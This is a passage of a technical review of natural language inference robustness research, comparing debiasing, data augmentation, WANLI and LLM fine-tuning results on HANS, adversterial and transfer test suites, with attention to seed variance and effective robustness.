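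Only the ensemble did well on both suites. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, which usually improves accuracy even without debiasing. The three reweighted models average 57.4 on transfer separately and reach 58.1 together, 0.1 above a single ordinary BERT. A fair baseline would be an ensemble of three ordinary BERTs, which Liu and colleagues didn't train. When they combined three ordinary RoBERTa large models in another experiment, the transfer average rose by 0.2 and the HANS score fell by 2.1. So the ensemble's high HANS score is probably partly due to debiasing, but its transfer score is not evidence that debiasing helped.

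### What text-swap augmentation changed

Liu and colleagues also tried doubling the training data with automatically altered copies of MNLI pairs. The simplest alteration swaps the premise and the hypothesis. A contradiction stays a contradiction when swapped, but the other labels can change, so the researchers had a strong ensemble of RoBERTa models relabel those pairs. Three people checked 50 of the swapped pairs and agreed with the label on 84%.

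The average over the seven adversarial columns rose from 72.4 to 73.6, while the transfer average fell from 58.0 to 57.6 and RTE fell from 75.4% to 73.3%. This looks like the same pattern as before, but neither the adversarial gain nor the transfer drop is robust. More than half of the adversarial gain came from one test made of MNLI pairs with premise and hypothesis swapped, and a model trained on swapped pairs ought to do better on that test. The HANS score fell slightly, from 63.8% to 63.5%.

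I would not call the mixed results on the transfer sets a loss of transfer. The RTE score fell by 2.1 points, which is six pairs if Liu and colleagues used the usual 277. Scores on SICK and SciTail, which are much larger, rose by 0.5 and 0.7 points, and the GLUE diagnostic score fell by 0.9.

Paraphrasing the hypotheses by translating them into German and back gave a similar result. The HANS score rose 2.7 points and the transfer average fell 0.3.

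### Adversarial sets that disagree with each other

Scores on different adversarial suites don't always rise and fall together. Across 30 training runs of their ten models, Liu and colleagues found that HANS scores correlated best with scores on two other sets: pairs whose individual words mislead a simple classifier, and the swapped pairs. HANS scores correlated only weakly with scores on a test of word meanings, in which the two sentences differ by a word or so. But when the researchers used a product of experts to debias BERT against word overlap, its scores rose on HANS and on the word-meaning test (from 85.6% to 87.8%), and fell by about a point on each of the two sets that had correlated best with HANS.

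The correlations arise mostly because stronger models do better on every test. They don't predict what happens when someone removes one particular shortcut. The rise on the word-meaning test makes sense because many of its pairs contradict each other despite sharing nearly all their words, and a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment gets those pairs wrong.

The results disagree less clearly for debiasing against hypothesis artefacts. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that it raised BERT's accuracy on the hard part of mismatched MNLI from 77.6% to 79.2% with a product of experts, and to 78.9% with debiased focal loss. HANS accuracy fell by 1.5 and 1.2 points respectively, but ordinary BERT's HANS score had a standard deviation of 1.9 points over four runs, so falls of that size could be chance. Liu and colleagues found that the same kind of debiasing left the HANS score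 unchanged or raised it by 1.9 points, and Moosavi and colleagues found that it raised the average over the three heuristics by about 2.5 points. These results suggest that debiasing against hypothesis artefacts has very little effect on a model's use of the overlap rule in either direction, as one would expect if the two shortcuts are separate.

The fall after debiasing against sentence length is much larger, from 63.8% to 56.9% with reweighting. MNLI accuracy also fell by about three points. It's not obvious why accuracy fell. HANS hypotheses tend to be shorter than their premises, so discounting pairs by length could easily shift the model's answers on them, but we can't tell in which direction without results by label.

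This may explain a conflict between two attempts to remove several shortcuts at once. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues debiased BERT against hypothesis artefacts and word overlap together, and kept most of both gains:

| Shortcut targeted | Method | MNLI mismatched | Hard pairs | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 84.5 | 77.6 | 61.9 |
| Word overlap | Product of experts | 84.6 | 77.9 | 66.3 |
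| Word overlap | Debiased focal loss | 84.3 | 77.7 | 69.3 |
| Both | Product of experts | 84.4 | 78.6 | 68.0 |
| Both | Debiased focal loss | 84.5 | 78.4 | 69.1 |

Liu and colleagues used the same formula for their combined product of experts, but their model scored below ordinary BERT on HANS. The main difference is that they included sentence length as a third shortcut, and debiasing for length alone lowers HANS scores. Length is the most likely cause, but their bias-only models also differed and could have contributed.

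Moosavi and colleagues tried a method that doesn't target a particular shortcut. They appended a short summary of who does what to whom to each training sentence. For example, "Someone takes the drink, then holds it" is followed by a note that "takes" has "someone" as its agent and "the drink" as its object, and likewise for "holds". They left the test sentences unchanged. BERT improved on every adversarial set they tried, whereas a product of experts that targeted word overlap raised accuracy on HANS but lowered it on hard MNLI pairs from 75.3% to 73.2%.

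When Moosavi and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI, most of the gains were small. The largest, from 62.9% to 69.8% on the lexical overlap part of HANS, is smaller than the baseline's standard deviation (7.8 points over five runs). RoBERTa trained on MNLI started from higher scores, and the extra information helped it on none of the sets and lowered all three of its HANS scores. They didn't use transfer sets, so the experiment can't show whether BERT had learned anything general about sentence structure.

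They also trained BERT on SWAG, a task of choosing the most plausible next sentence, in which word overlap is useless as a cue. When they added a wrong ending that reused the premise's words in a different order, BERT chose correctly only 27.7% of the time, about what guessing among four endings would give. This complicates the idea of removing a shortcut from the training data, because the preference for overlap must have come from somewhere other than a correlation in SWAG, perhaps from pretraining. Training a bias-only model on SWAG would therefore have revealed nothing to discount. Adding the summaries raised BERT's score on the altered questions to 47.1% and RoBERTa's from 49.1% to 60.9%, though both models lost about two points on the ordinary SWAG questions.

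### Training data that suits one test and not another

Changing the training set produces bigger disagreements than changing the loss. Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa base on different NLI datasets and kept everything else the same. The last row adds DNLI, a collection of other language tasks converted to NLI.

| Training data | HANS | Adversarial average | RTE | SICK | SciTail | Transfer average |
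|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 77.8 | 80.9 | 55.9 | 69.0 | 62.0 |
| SNLI | 67.4 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 57.8 | 49.6 | 54.0 |
| ANLI | 57.9 | 70.2 | 80.6 | 51.2 | 63.7 | 57.3 |
| MNLI and SNLI | 73.3 | 79.4 | 81.2 | 57.5 | 67.4 | 61.7 |
| MNLI, SNLI, ANLI and DNLI | 77.0 | 80.7 | 83.7 | 57.3 | 70.5 | 63.4 |

Models trained on ANLI do as well on RTE as models trained on MNLI, with less than half the training data, but they score 14 points lower on HANS. ANLI's premises are short passages, mostly from Wikipedia, and many of its items need background knowledge. RTE is similar in both respects, while HANS is similar in neither. This probably explains why the results differ, although ANLI's smaller size could also matter.

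Training on SNLI gives a higher score on SICK than training on MNLI, but a score 19 points lower on SciTail. The higher SICK score is only about a point above what always answering "neutral" would get, and much of the SciTail gap probably comes from counting every "contradiction" answer as wrong, so neither result is much evidence about inference.

Adding SNLI to MNLI raised the adversarial average by 1.6 points and lowered the transfer average by 0.3. Over half of that gain came from SNLI-Hard, which stops being out-of-distribution once SNLI is in the training data. Only the mixture of all four datasets clearly improved both averages. It contains over three times as many pairs as MNLI, from very different sources, so the improvement could come from the amount of data or its variety.

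### Transfer up, HANS flat

The opposite pattern is rarer. *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues, 2022) introduces SLR-NLI, a model that splits the hypothesis into pieces and judges each against the premise. The pair is a contradiction if the model finds any contradicted piece, neutral if it finds a neutral piece but no contradicted one, and entailment if it finds neither. For example, if the premise describes a man in a wetsuit walking out of the water, and "carrying a surfboard" is the only piece of the hypothesis it doesn't support, the pair is neutral.

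With the full SNLI training set, this costs about half a point of accuracy. The interesting results come from training on only 1,000 SNLI pairs, where the model also learned from human notes about which words decide the label:

| Training on 1,000 SNLI pairs | SNLI | SNLI-Hard | MNLI mismatched | SICK | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 73.9 | 59.3 | 49.2 | 52.2 | 50.3 |
| SLR-NLI | 74.1 | 59.5 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
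| Reweighting | 70.9 | 59.8 | 47.0 | 48.7 | 50.0 |
| Product of experts | 61.3 | 54.4 | 41.7 | 45.9 | 50.3 |

SLR-NLI gained eight points on MNLI and nothing on SICK or HANS. Its HANS average over five runs was 50.00%, the score a model gets by giving every item the same answer. Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues point out that every word of a HANS hypothesis is already in the premise, so looking at smaller pieces of the hypothesis doesn't help. For example, "The doctor" and "paid the actor" both seem well supported by "The doctor was paid by the actor", and the error appears only when they are combined.

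The design therefore explains why HANS accuracy didn't improve, but it doesn't show that the method can't improve it. Ordinary BERT was also at chance after 1,000 pairs, which may be too little data for any model to learn the distinction. The cause of the MNLI gain is also unclear, because the baseline lacked the human notes. But SLR-NLI still gained about seven points on MNLI when trained on 1,000 SICK pairs, which have no such notes, so the splitting itself seems to help. HANS accuracy fell from 53.2% to 50.6% in that experiment.

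The two debiasing methods in the table did worse than ordinary training nearly everywhere. Discounting easy pairs leaves little to learn from when the training set has only 1,000 pairs.

### Fewer artefacts without better scores

If artefacts cause poor transfer, models trained on data with fewer of them should transfer better. *Counterfactually augmented* data allows a direct test, because crowdworkers edit an existing pair as little as possible to change its label, so most of the wording can no longer predict the label. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa base on 8,300 such pairs, including the 1,700 SNLI pairs the workers started from. They compared it with RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and ran each training 20 times.

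The model trained on edited data did no better on MNLI than a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. The two also scored about the same on most stress tests and on the GLUE diagnostic set. On the negation stress test, the model trained on edited data did worse, even than one trained on the 1,700 original pairs alone. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edited pairs strengthened a link between negation and contradiction that the original pairs already contained.

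All their models scored below 3% on HANS. A model that always answers "entailment" gets half of HANS right, so this figure presumably covers only the items that are not entailed.

Models trained on the edited data did better on MNLI than those trained on the 1,700 original pairs alone, and Huang and colleagues suggest that greater variety may be the reason. Adding the edited pairs roughly doubled the number of different four-word sequences, from 21,500 to 42,500. The ordinary set of 8,300 pairs contains 60,200, since its pairs don't repeat one another's wording as edited pairs do. The edited data's lower variety could have cancelled out a benefit from having fewer artefacts, but testing this would require edited data as varied as the ordinary data, which this experiment didn't have.

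### Higher scores on both kinds of test

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported gains of up to 7.4 points on HANS with the default settings and 0.2 to 3.8 points on ten transfer sets, but the two gains came from different models. They trained the HANS models on MNLI to counter word-overlap bias and the transfer models on SNLI to counter hypothesis artefacts. Nobody tested the HANS models on the transfer sets, which is the test that would bear on Liu and colleagues' results.

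The table shows some of the transfer results. Researchers generated the SPR dataset automatically from annotations about participants in events. In QQP, the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Test set | BERT, ordinary | BERT, focal loss | BERT, product | InferSent, ordinary | InferSent, focal loss | InferSent, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 57.1 | 57.9 | 57.3 | 54.1 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
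| SciTail | 67.6 | 69.3 | 71.4 | 64.3 | 65.2 | 63.2 |
| GLUE diagnostic | 54.1 | 54.8 | 54.7 | 48.7 | 46.8 | 49.1 |
| SPR | 59.9 | 61.4 | 62.5 | 41.3 | 48.0 | 50.5 |
| QQP | 67.8 | 69.3 | 68.6 | 61.8 | 66.2 | 66.4 |
| MNLI mismatched | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.5 | 57.0 | 57.8 | 57.8 |

BERT's gains are small, but they appear on all ten sets other than MNLI. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had expected MNLI to be the exception because its artefacts closely resemble SNLI's. This pattern is good evidence that artefacts were hurting the model's performance on the other sets. However, the researchers chose the strength of debiasing separately for each test set, using labelled examples from that set, and this alone could produce gains of about a point.

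The weaker InferSent shows a more uneven picture. The product of experts raised BERT by 3.8 points on SciTail and lowered InferSent by 1.1.

A product of experts against hypothesis artefacts helped transfer here but hurt it in the study by Liu and colleagues, and it is still unclear why. Labels are easier to predict from the hypothesis alone in SNLI than in MNLI, so a model trained on SNLI has more to gain from ignoring these artefacts. But the two studies also differed in tuning, in most of their transfer sets and in how they scored SciTail, and any of these might explain the conflicting results.

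Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, compared four ways of improving a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI. They added MNLI to the training data; they added slightly altered copies of SNLI pairs; they debiased the model with a variant of the product of experts; and they filtered the data, deleting the 90% of pairs that simple classifiers found easiest. All four raised the average out-of-domain score, and filtering raised it most. That average mixes ten columns from HANS, the GLUE diagnostic set and the stress tests, so it helps to separate them:

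| Training | SNLI | HANS | GLUE diagnostic | Stress tests | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.6 | 46.1 | 62.0 | 77.1 | 61.7 |
| SNLI and MNLI | 87.8 | 50.8 | 62.4 | 77.1 | 63.3 |
| Altered copies | 87.2 | 50.7 | 62.2 | 76.9 | 63.1 |
| Debiasing | 81.8 | 51.2 | 62.4 | 76.9 | 63.4 |
| Filtering | 62.6 | 59.6 | 62.0 | 76.9 | 65.8 |

Filtering raised the HANS score by 13.5 points, left the diagnostic score unchanged, and lowered the SNLI score by 27 points. The HANS gain may not reflect better understanding. Before filtering, the separate scores for subsequences and constituents were 28% and 22%, well below the 50% a model would get by always giving the same answer, so they probably cover only the non-entailed items. If so, a model could raise these scores just by answering "entailment" less often.

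Gokhale and colleagues also tested the models on SNLI sentences with altered words and characters, where filtering lowered average accuracy from 79.7% to 64.3%. They call this a loss of robustness, but the filtered model scored only 62.6% on the unaltered sentences, so the alterations did not lower its average accuracy.

### WANLI

The most consistent improvement came from building a new training set. To make *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) started with the MNLI pairs on which a RoBERTa model's predictions had varied most during training. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 each of these pairs along with four similar pairs that had the same label, and GPT-3 wrote new pairs like them. For example, it wrote a pair in which 1% of the seats are vacant and 99% are occupied, based on an MNLI pair about a 5% chance that a part is free of defects. The researchers kept the new pairs on which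 RoBERTa's predictions had varied most, and crowdworkers then labelled these and corrected a few. The final dataset has 107,885 pairs.

They trained RoBERTa large on MNLI, on WANLI, or on both:

| Test set | MNLI | MNLI and WANLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 78.1 | 82.0 | 89.3 |
| ANLI | 32.4 | 36.8 | 41.1 |
| GLUE diagnostic | 68.5 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| FEVER-NLI (fact checking) | 68.3 | 70.8 | 70.1 |
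| NQ-NLI (answers to search questions) | 62.3 | 63.2 | 64.2 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 52.7 | 68.4 | 81.4 |

A model trained on WANLI beat one trained on MNLI on all eight test sets, including two adversarial sets and several independent ones, although WANLI has only a quarter as many pairs. A shift towards predicting "not entailed" is unlikely to explain the HANS score, because 37% of WANLI's pairs are entailed, compared with a third of MNLI's.

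Adding MNLI back to the training data made the model worse on every set in the table except FEVER-NLI. More data should normally help, so this suggests that the model was learning something harmful from MNLI's easy pairs. WANLI's labels are also harder to predict from the hypothesis alone. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on a balanced version of WANLI, compared with 49.6% on an equally large sample of MNLI.

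Other additions to MNLI did far less to raise the HANS score. Adding ANLI's adversarially written examples raised the ANLI score by 21 points, but the HANS score stayed at 78% and the diagnostic score fell by 1.6 points. Adding about 90,000 pairs made to have high word overlap raised the HANS score by only one point.

It is still unclear whether WANLI worked because of the choice of ambiguous pairs, the variety of GPT-3's sentences, or the human labelling. The team couldn't afford to build separate datasets leaving out each ingredient in turn. They also picked the pairs using the same kind of model that they later trained. They did not test on RTE, SICK or SciTail.

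### Fine-tuning large language models on SNLI

The experiments described so far start from models that can't do NLI until they are trained on it. Large language models can do it without that training, so fine-tuning may also weaken abilities they already have. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025, revised 2026), Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both well behind the best models of late 2026, on 10,000 SNLI pairs. They compared each fine-tuned model with the original model, which was given a few worked examples in the prompt.

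They divided their eleven out-of-distribution test sets by difficulty, counting a set as harder if their GPT-4o-mini baseline scores below 70% on it. The harder group contains the three rounds of ANLI, the WANLI test set, COPA-NLI (about everyday causes and effects), and the part of the INLI dataset with entailments that a speaker implies without stating. The easier group contains the two halves of MNLI, FEVER-NLI, SciTail and the rest of INLI. This division differs from the one between adversarial and transfer suites, since only ANLI was written to defeat a model. HANS is not among the eleven sets.

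They then replaced up to 1,500 of the 10,000 training pairs with pairs the language model had written. Some of the new pairs were short and simple, while others had a four-sentence premise and a hypothesis that depended on several parts of it.

| Model | Training | SNLI | Harder sets | Easier sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | SNLI | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
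| GPT-4o-mini | SNLI with simple new pairs | 92.5 | 58.8 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | SNLI with complex new pairs | 92.3 | 60.9 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | None | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | SNLI | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | SNLI with simple new pairs | 92.5 | 64.4 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | SNLI with complex new pairs | 92.6 | 68.7 | 83.5 |

Fine-tuning raised SNLI accuracy by 7 to 10 points but lowered accuracy on the harder sets by 5.1 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11.0 for Gemini. On the easier sets, GPT-4o-mini lost 3.4 points and Gemini gained 2.2. The test sets were sorted into harder and easier groups by GPT-4o-mini's scores. If those scores came from the fine-tuned model, the sorting could exaggerate GPT-4o-mini's loss on the harder sets, but it can't explain Gemini's loss, which is twice as large.

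Training on simple new pairs helped both models on the easier sets but not on the harder ones. Half of GPT-4o-mini's gain on the easier sets came from a nine-point rise on SciTail. On the harder sets, it improved on WANLI and the first round of ANLI, but its accuracy on implied entailments fell from 61% to 52%, which pulled its average down. Training on plain, literal examples may have made it accept as entailed only what is explicit in the premise. Gemini's accuracy on implied entailments didn't fall, and its largest drop was on COPA-NLI, so the two models may have had different problems.

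Complex new pairs helped both models on both the easier and the harder sets. With a third model, Cohere's Command R, they helped on the easier sets but lowered the average on the harder ones by 1.2 points.

The researchers also tried replacing some of the training pairs with harder ones from SNLI. The best method picked the pairs that the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini was least certain about, and raised the model's average on the harder sets by 1.5 points. Nearly all of that gain came from COPA-NLI, where the score rose by 7.5 points. Picking pairs that the model had got wrong didn't help. When one of the researchers read 50 of these, 54% seemed to have the wrong label, compared with 4% of ordinary SNLI pairs.

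None of these remedies restored either model's original accuracy on the harder sets. Gemini fine-tuned with complex new pairs still scores eight points below Gemini without fine-tuning. Harder training data recovers part of the loss, so the simplicity of SNLI's captions is probably one cause. The models may also have learned SNLI's conventions about what counts as neutral or contradictory, which would lower their scores on other datasets without making them worse at reasoning. Testing on HANS before and after fine-tuning would have shown whether they had also learned the overlap rule.

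## Comparisons across models, random seeds and tuning choices

The results of adversarial and transfer suites often disagree for a debiased model, but they agree closely on which of several different models is best. The table shows the ten models that Liu and colleagues trained on MNLI.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | Adversarial average | Transfer average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 70.5 | 53.9 | 51.7 | 30.6 |
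| InferSent with ELMo | 72.5 | 55.2 | 52.8 | 28.9 |
| DAM | 70.3 | 50.2 | 55.0 | 32.5 |
| ESIM | 77.3 | 49.8 | 60.1 | 32.5 |
| BERT base | 83.5 | 63.8 | 72.4 | 58.0 |
| BERT large | 85.7 | 70.4 | 75.7 | 60.2 |
| XLNet base | 86.6 | 71.2 | 75.9 | 59.9 |
| RoBERTa base | 87.4 | 72.0 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| XLNet large | 89.3 | 76.7 | 81.3 | 65.0 |
| RoBERTa large | 89.9 | 80.0 | 81.5 | 66.1 |

The correlation between the two averages is 0.99. It is also 0.99 among the six pretrained models alone, so the older models' doubtful scores on SICK and SciTail don't create it, though they do make the transfer average rise too steeply. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2020) gives a further reason to doubt those scores. It reports 55.6% on SICK for ESIM trained on SNLI and MNLI together, whereas Liu and colleagues got 25.1%. All eight models in the 2020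 paper, up to RoBERTa large, scored between 55.6% and 57.8%, so SICK hardly separates strong models from weak ones.

HANS scores and transfer averages have a correlation of 0.95 across the ten models in the table, but the correlation is zero across ordinary BERT base and the nine debiased versions of it that Liu and colleagues trained.

A simple model explains the difference. Suppose that each score depends partly on a model's general skill g and partly on things that matter only for that suite:

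adversarial score = a·g + u, and transfer score = b·g + v.

Among the ten models, g varies much more than u and v, so the two scores rise together. Debiasing leaves g almost unchanged and mainly affects u. It may leave v unchanged, or lower it if the shortcut was useful on the transfer sets. The correlation across models therefore doesn't show that raising a model's adversarial score by debiasing will also raise its transfer score.

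The correlations between adversarial sets need the same caution. They come from three training runs of each of ten models, so the 30 runs are closer to ten independent observations than to thirty. Across those runs, HANS correlated most strongly with the misleading-word pairs and the swapped pairs. In the ten medians that Liu and colleagues published, HANS instead correlates most strongly with the stress tests (0.98), followed by SNLI-Hard (0.94), the misleading-word pairs (0.92), the swapped pairs (0.89) and the word-meaning test (0.84).

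With ten observations, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.84 runs from roughly 0.45 to 0.96, so the order of these correlations means little. The models also aren't independent, since six of them are three designs in two sizes each. With so few architectures, researchers can show that better models do better on nearly every test, but not which tests measure the same weakness. To show that, they need models of equal general skill that differ in one respect.

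### Effective robustness

If stronger models do better on every test, a debiasing method should be judged by how much it raises a score above what general skill would predict. *Effective robustness* is a model's out-of-distribution accuracy minus the accuracy predicted from its in-distribution accuracy. Researchers proposed the measure for image classifiers in 2020, according to *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023).

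The measure works only if accuracy on an ordinary test set is a good predictor of accuracy on a shifted one, and for images it often is. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's two accuracies against each other on scales stretched near 0% and 100%. The points usually fell close to a straight line. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and a newer set built in a similar way, the line explained 99.7% of the variance across 1,060 models. More training data, longer training or different settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

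One exception Miller and colleagues found was spotting tumours in tissue samples from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from chance (50%) to 95% on the new one. Miller and colleagues tested no language tasks, so we can't tell from their results whether NLI is more like the photographs or the tissue samples.

Straight lines fitted to the six pretrained models in the ten-model table give a rough check. For each extra point on MNLI, they predict 2.3 more points on HANS and 1.3 more on the transfer average. All six models are within 1.2 points of the HANS line and 1.4 points of the transfer line. The next table applies both lines to ordinary BERT base and four of its debiased versions.

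| BERT base, shortcut targeted | MNLI | HANS, predicted | HANS, actual | Transfer, predicted | Transfer, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 57.3 | 58.0 |
| Word overlap, product of experts | 82.8 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 56.4 | 56.6 |
| Word overlap, reweighting | 84.2 | 65.7 | 69.2 | 58.2 | 56.8 |
| Sentence length, reweighting | 80.3 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 53.1 | 57.9 |
| All three, weights multiplied | 84.0 | 65.2 | 54.6 | 57.9 | 57.1 |

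The product-of-experts model debiased against word overlap is 8.6 points above the HANS line, much further than any ordinary model. Its transfer accuracy is 1.4 points lower than ordinary BERT's, but its lower MNLI accuracy predicts a drop of 0.9, so much of the loss may simply reflect a slightly weaker model. The reweighted model is 1.4 points below the transfer line, and lower MNLI accuracy can't explain this because its MNLI accuracy rose. However, XLNet base is equally far below the line without any debiasing.

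A weakness of effective robustness is that a model can gain it by getting worse on MNLI, as the model debiased against sentence length did. That model is 4.8 points above the transfer line but scores no higher than ordinary BERT on transfer. Its MNLI accuracy is also below the range of the six models, so the prediction is an extrapolation. Its HANS score fell by seven points, to almost exactly what its low MNLI accuracy predicts. That could be a coincidence, because the model with multiplied weights did even worse on HANS while keeping its MNLI accuracy.

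Later work showed that the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy does not always hold. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found several datasets on which the models that did best out of distribution were less accurate in distribution than some other models. A product-of-experts model that gains accuracy on HANS but loses it on MNLI fits this pattern.

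Differences in training data can also distort comparisons of robustness. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web, had seemed unusually robust compared with models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* predicts accuracy from several in-distribution test sets instead of one, and CLIP's apparent advantage disappears. The same problem would arise in NLI if someone used MNLI accuracy to compare a model trained on WANLI with one trained on MNLI. MNLI is in-distribution only for the second model, so the WANLI model would look robust partly because its MNLI accuracy was measured at a disadvantage.

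### Does robustness follow from performance?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that large language models become robust on a task once they master it, so researchers may not need to study robustness separately as much. They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets. Each question came in 24 versions, which differed in wording, worked examples, stray characters or the randomness of the model's output. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer to all 24. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.

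The datasets range from film-review sentiment, where the models got 95% to 97% right, to graduate-level science. A high correlation is unsurprising across such a wide range of difficulty, for the same reason as in the ten-model table. Models with nearly equal accuracy can still differ a lot in robustness. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were one percentage point apart in accuracy, but the larger was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

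Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also point out that the models were much more consistent than chance. A model with an independent 96% chance of being right on each version would get all 24 right only 38% of the time, whereas the models gave consistent answers to 81% to 94% of the film reviews. But questions differ in difficulty, and that alone makes a model beat this baseline. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, with an average accuracy of 84%. All 100 models were right on 66% of the pairs and all were wrong on 5%, whereas with independent errors practically no pair would have had 100 correct answers.

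For adversarial suites, the larger problem is that a model's answers can be consistent but wrong. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap will give the same wrong answer to a HANS item however the prompt is formatted. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested only changes that preserve meaning, used no NLI dataset, and say that their conclusions may not extend to adversarial attacks. Their finding is therefore compatible with a model that does well on MNLI and fails HANS.

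*On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) compares the two kinds of robustness directly. The relation was roughly neutral for Llama 2 7B, negative for Llama 2 13B and positive for the larger Mixtral 8x7B, a change the paper links to model size and architecture. But each benchmark contributes only three or four strategies, with scores rescaled from 0 to 1, and the reported "correlation coefficient" is the slope of a fitted line. Three models with so few points each are not enough to establish a trend with size.

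### Random seeds

The 100 BERT models are the best available example of models with nearly equal general skill. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the matched MNLI development set. Every run began from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the random seed, which determined the order of the training pairs and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

They were also nearly identical on the entailed half of HANS. The table shows their accuracy on the other half, where the three heuristics give the wrong answer.

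| HANS items not entailed | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Lexical overlap: subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Lexical overlap: prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Lexical overlap: relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Lexical overlap: conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Lexical overlap: passive | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
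| Subsequence, all | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Constituent, all | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

Accuracy on the swapped sentences ranges from 0.0% to 66.2%. Some models nearly always accept that "The doctor visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctor", while others usually reject it. As with the tissue samples, accuracy on the standard test, here MNLI, does not reflect this difference.

Non-entailed lexical overlap items make up a sixth of HANS, so moving from the lowest to the highest score on them raises the total by 8.3 points. A researcher who compared one low-scoring ordinary run with one high-scoring debiased run could report a gain of eight points for a debiasing method that has no effect. The BERT model in the original HANS paper scored 0% on swapped sentences, which is the bottom of the range, but its 0% on passives was typical, since none of the 100 models scored above 4%.

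McCoy and colleagues suspect that many different solutions fit MNLI equally well, so chance determines which one a model learns in a given training run. MNLI contains few examples where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer, which fits this explanation. They suggest either training data that covers more constructions or model designs that favour solutions based on grammar from the start.

Pretraining adds more variation. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT base 25 times from scratch and fine-tuned each copy five times. Accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed. Two fine-tuned models agreed on 88% of these items if they started from the same pretrained copy, and on 82% if they didn't. Debiasing experiments usually start from the one BERT that Google released, so repeating the fine-tuning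 can show that a method works for that copy, but not that it would work for a newly pretrained one.

Zhou and colleagues looked at more test sets, with ten seeds per model, and found out why some are so unstable. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a model gets item i right and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of accuracy over seeds on N items then has two parts:

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ), where the second sum covers all pairs with i < j.

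The first part comes from items flipping independently between right and wrong, and the second from items flipping together. The table shows the results for BERT base, and its last column gives the standard deviation that would remain if the items varied independently.

| Test set | Accuracy | Standard deviation over seeds | If items varied independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 84.7 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
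| SNLI-Hard | 81.3 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| SICK | 57.2 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| HANS | 62.3 | 1.51 | 0.10 |
| Number stress test | 39.0 | 3.76 | 0.33 |

HANS has 30,000 items, but models tend to get items from the same template right or wrong together. HANS scores vary across seeds about as much as scores on a test with 130 independent items would, and generating more sentences from the same templates wouldn't reduce that variation. Rule-generated number problems have the same weakness. SICK scores are stable across seeds, but every run scores close to what a model would get by always answering "neutral", so this stability is weak evidence that the test is useful.

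Variation between seeds could explain some of the reported gains in HANS scores, but not all of them. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues averaged four runs each for ordinary BERT and debiased focal loss. Their 7.4-point gain is more than seven times its standard error, so seeds can't explain it. Liu and colleagues report the median of three runs. If their runs vary as much as those of Zhou and colleagues, the difference between two such medians has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Their 7.2-point gain from the product of experts against word overlap is much larger than that, but the 1.9-point gain from reweighting against hypothesis artefacts could easily be chance.

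### Too few test items

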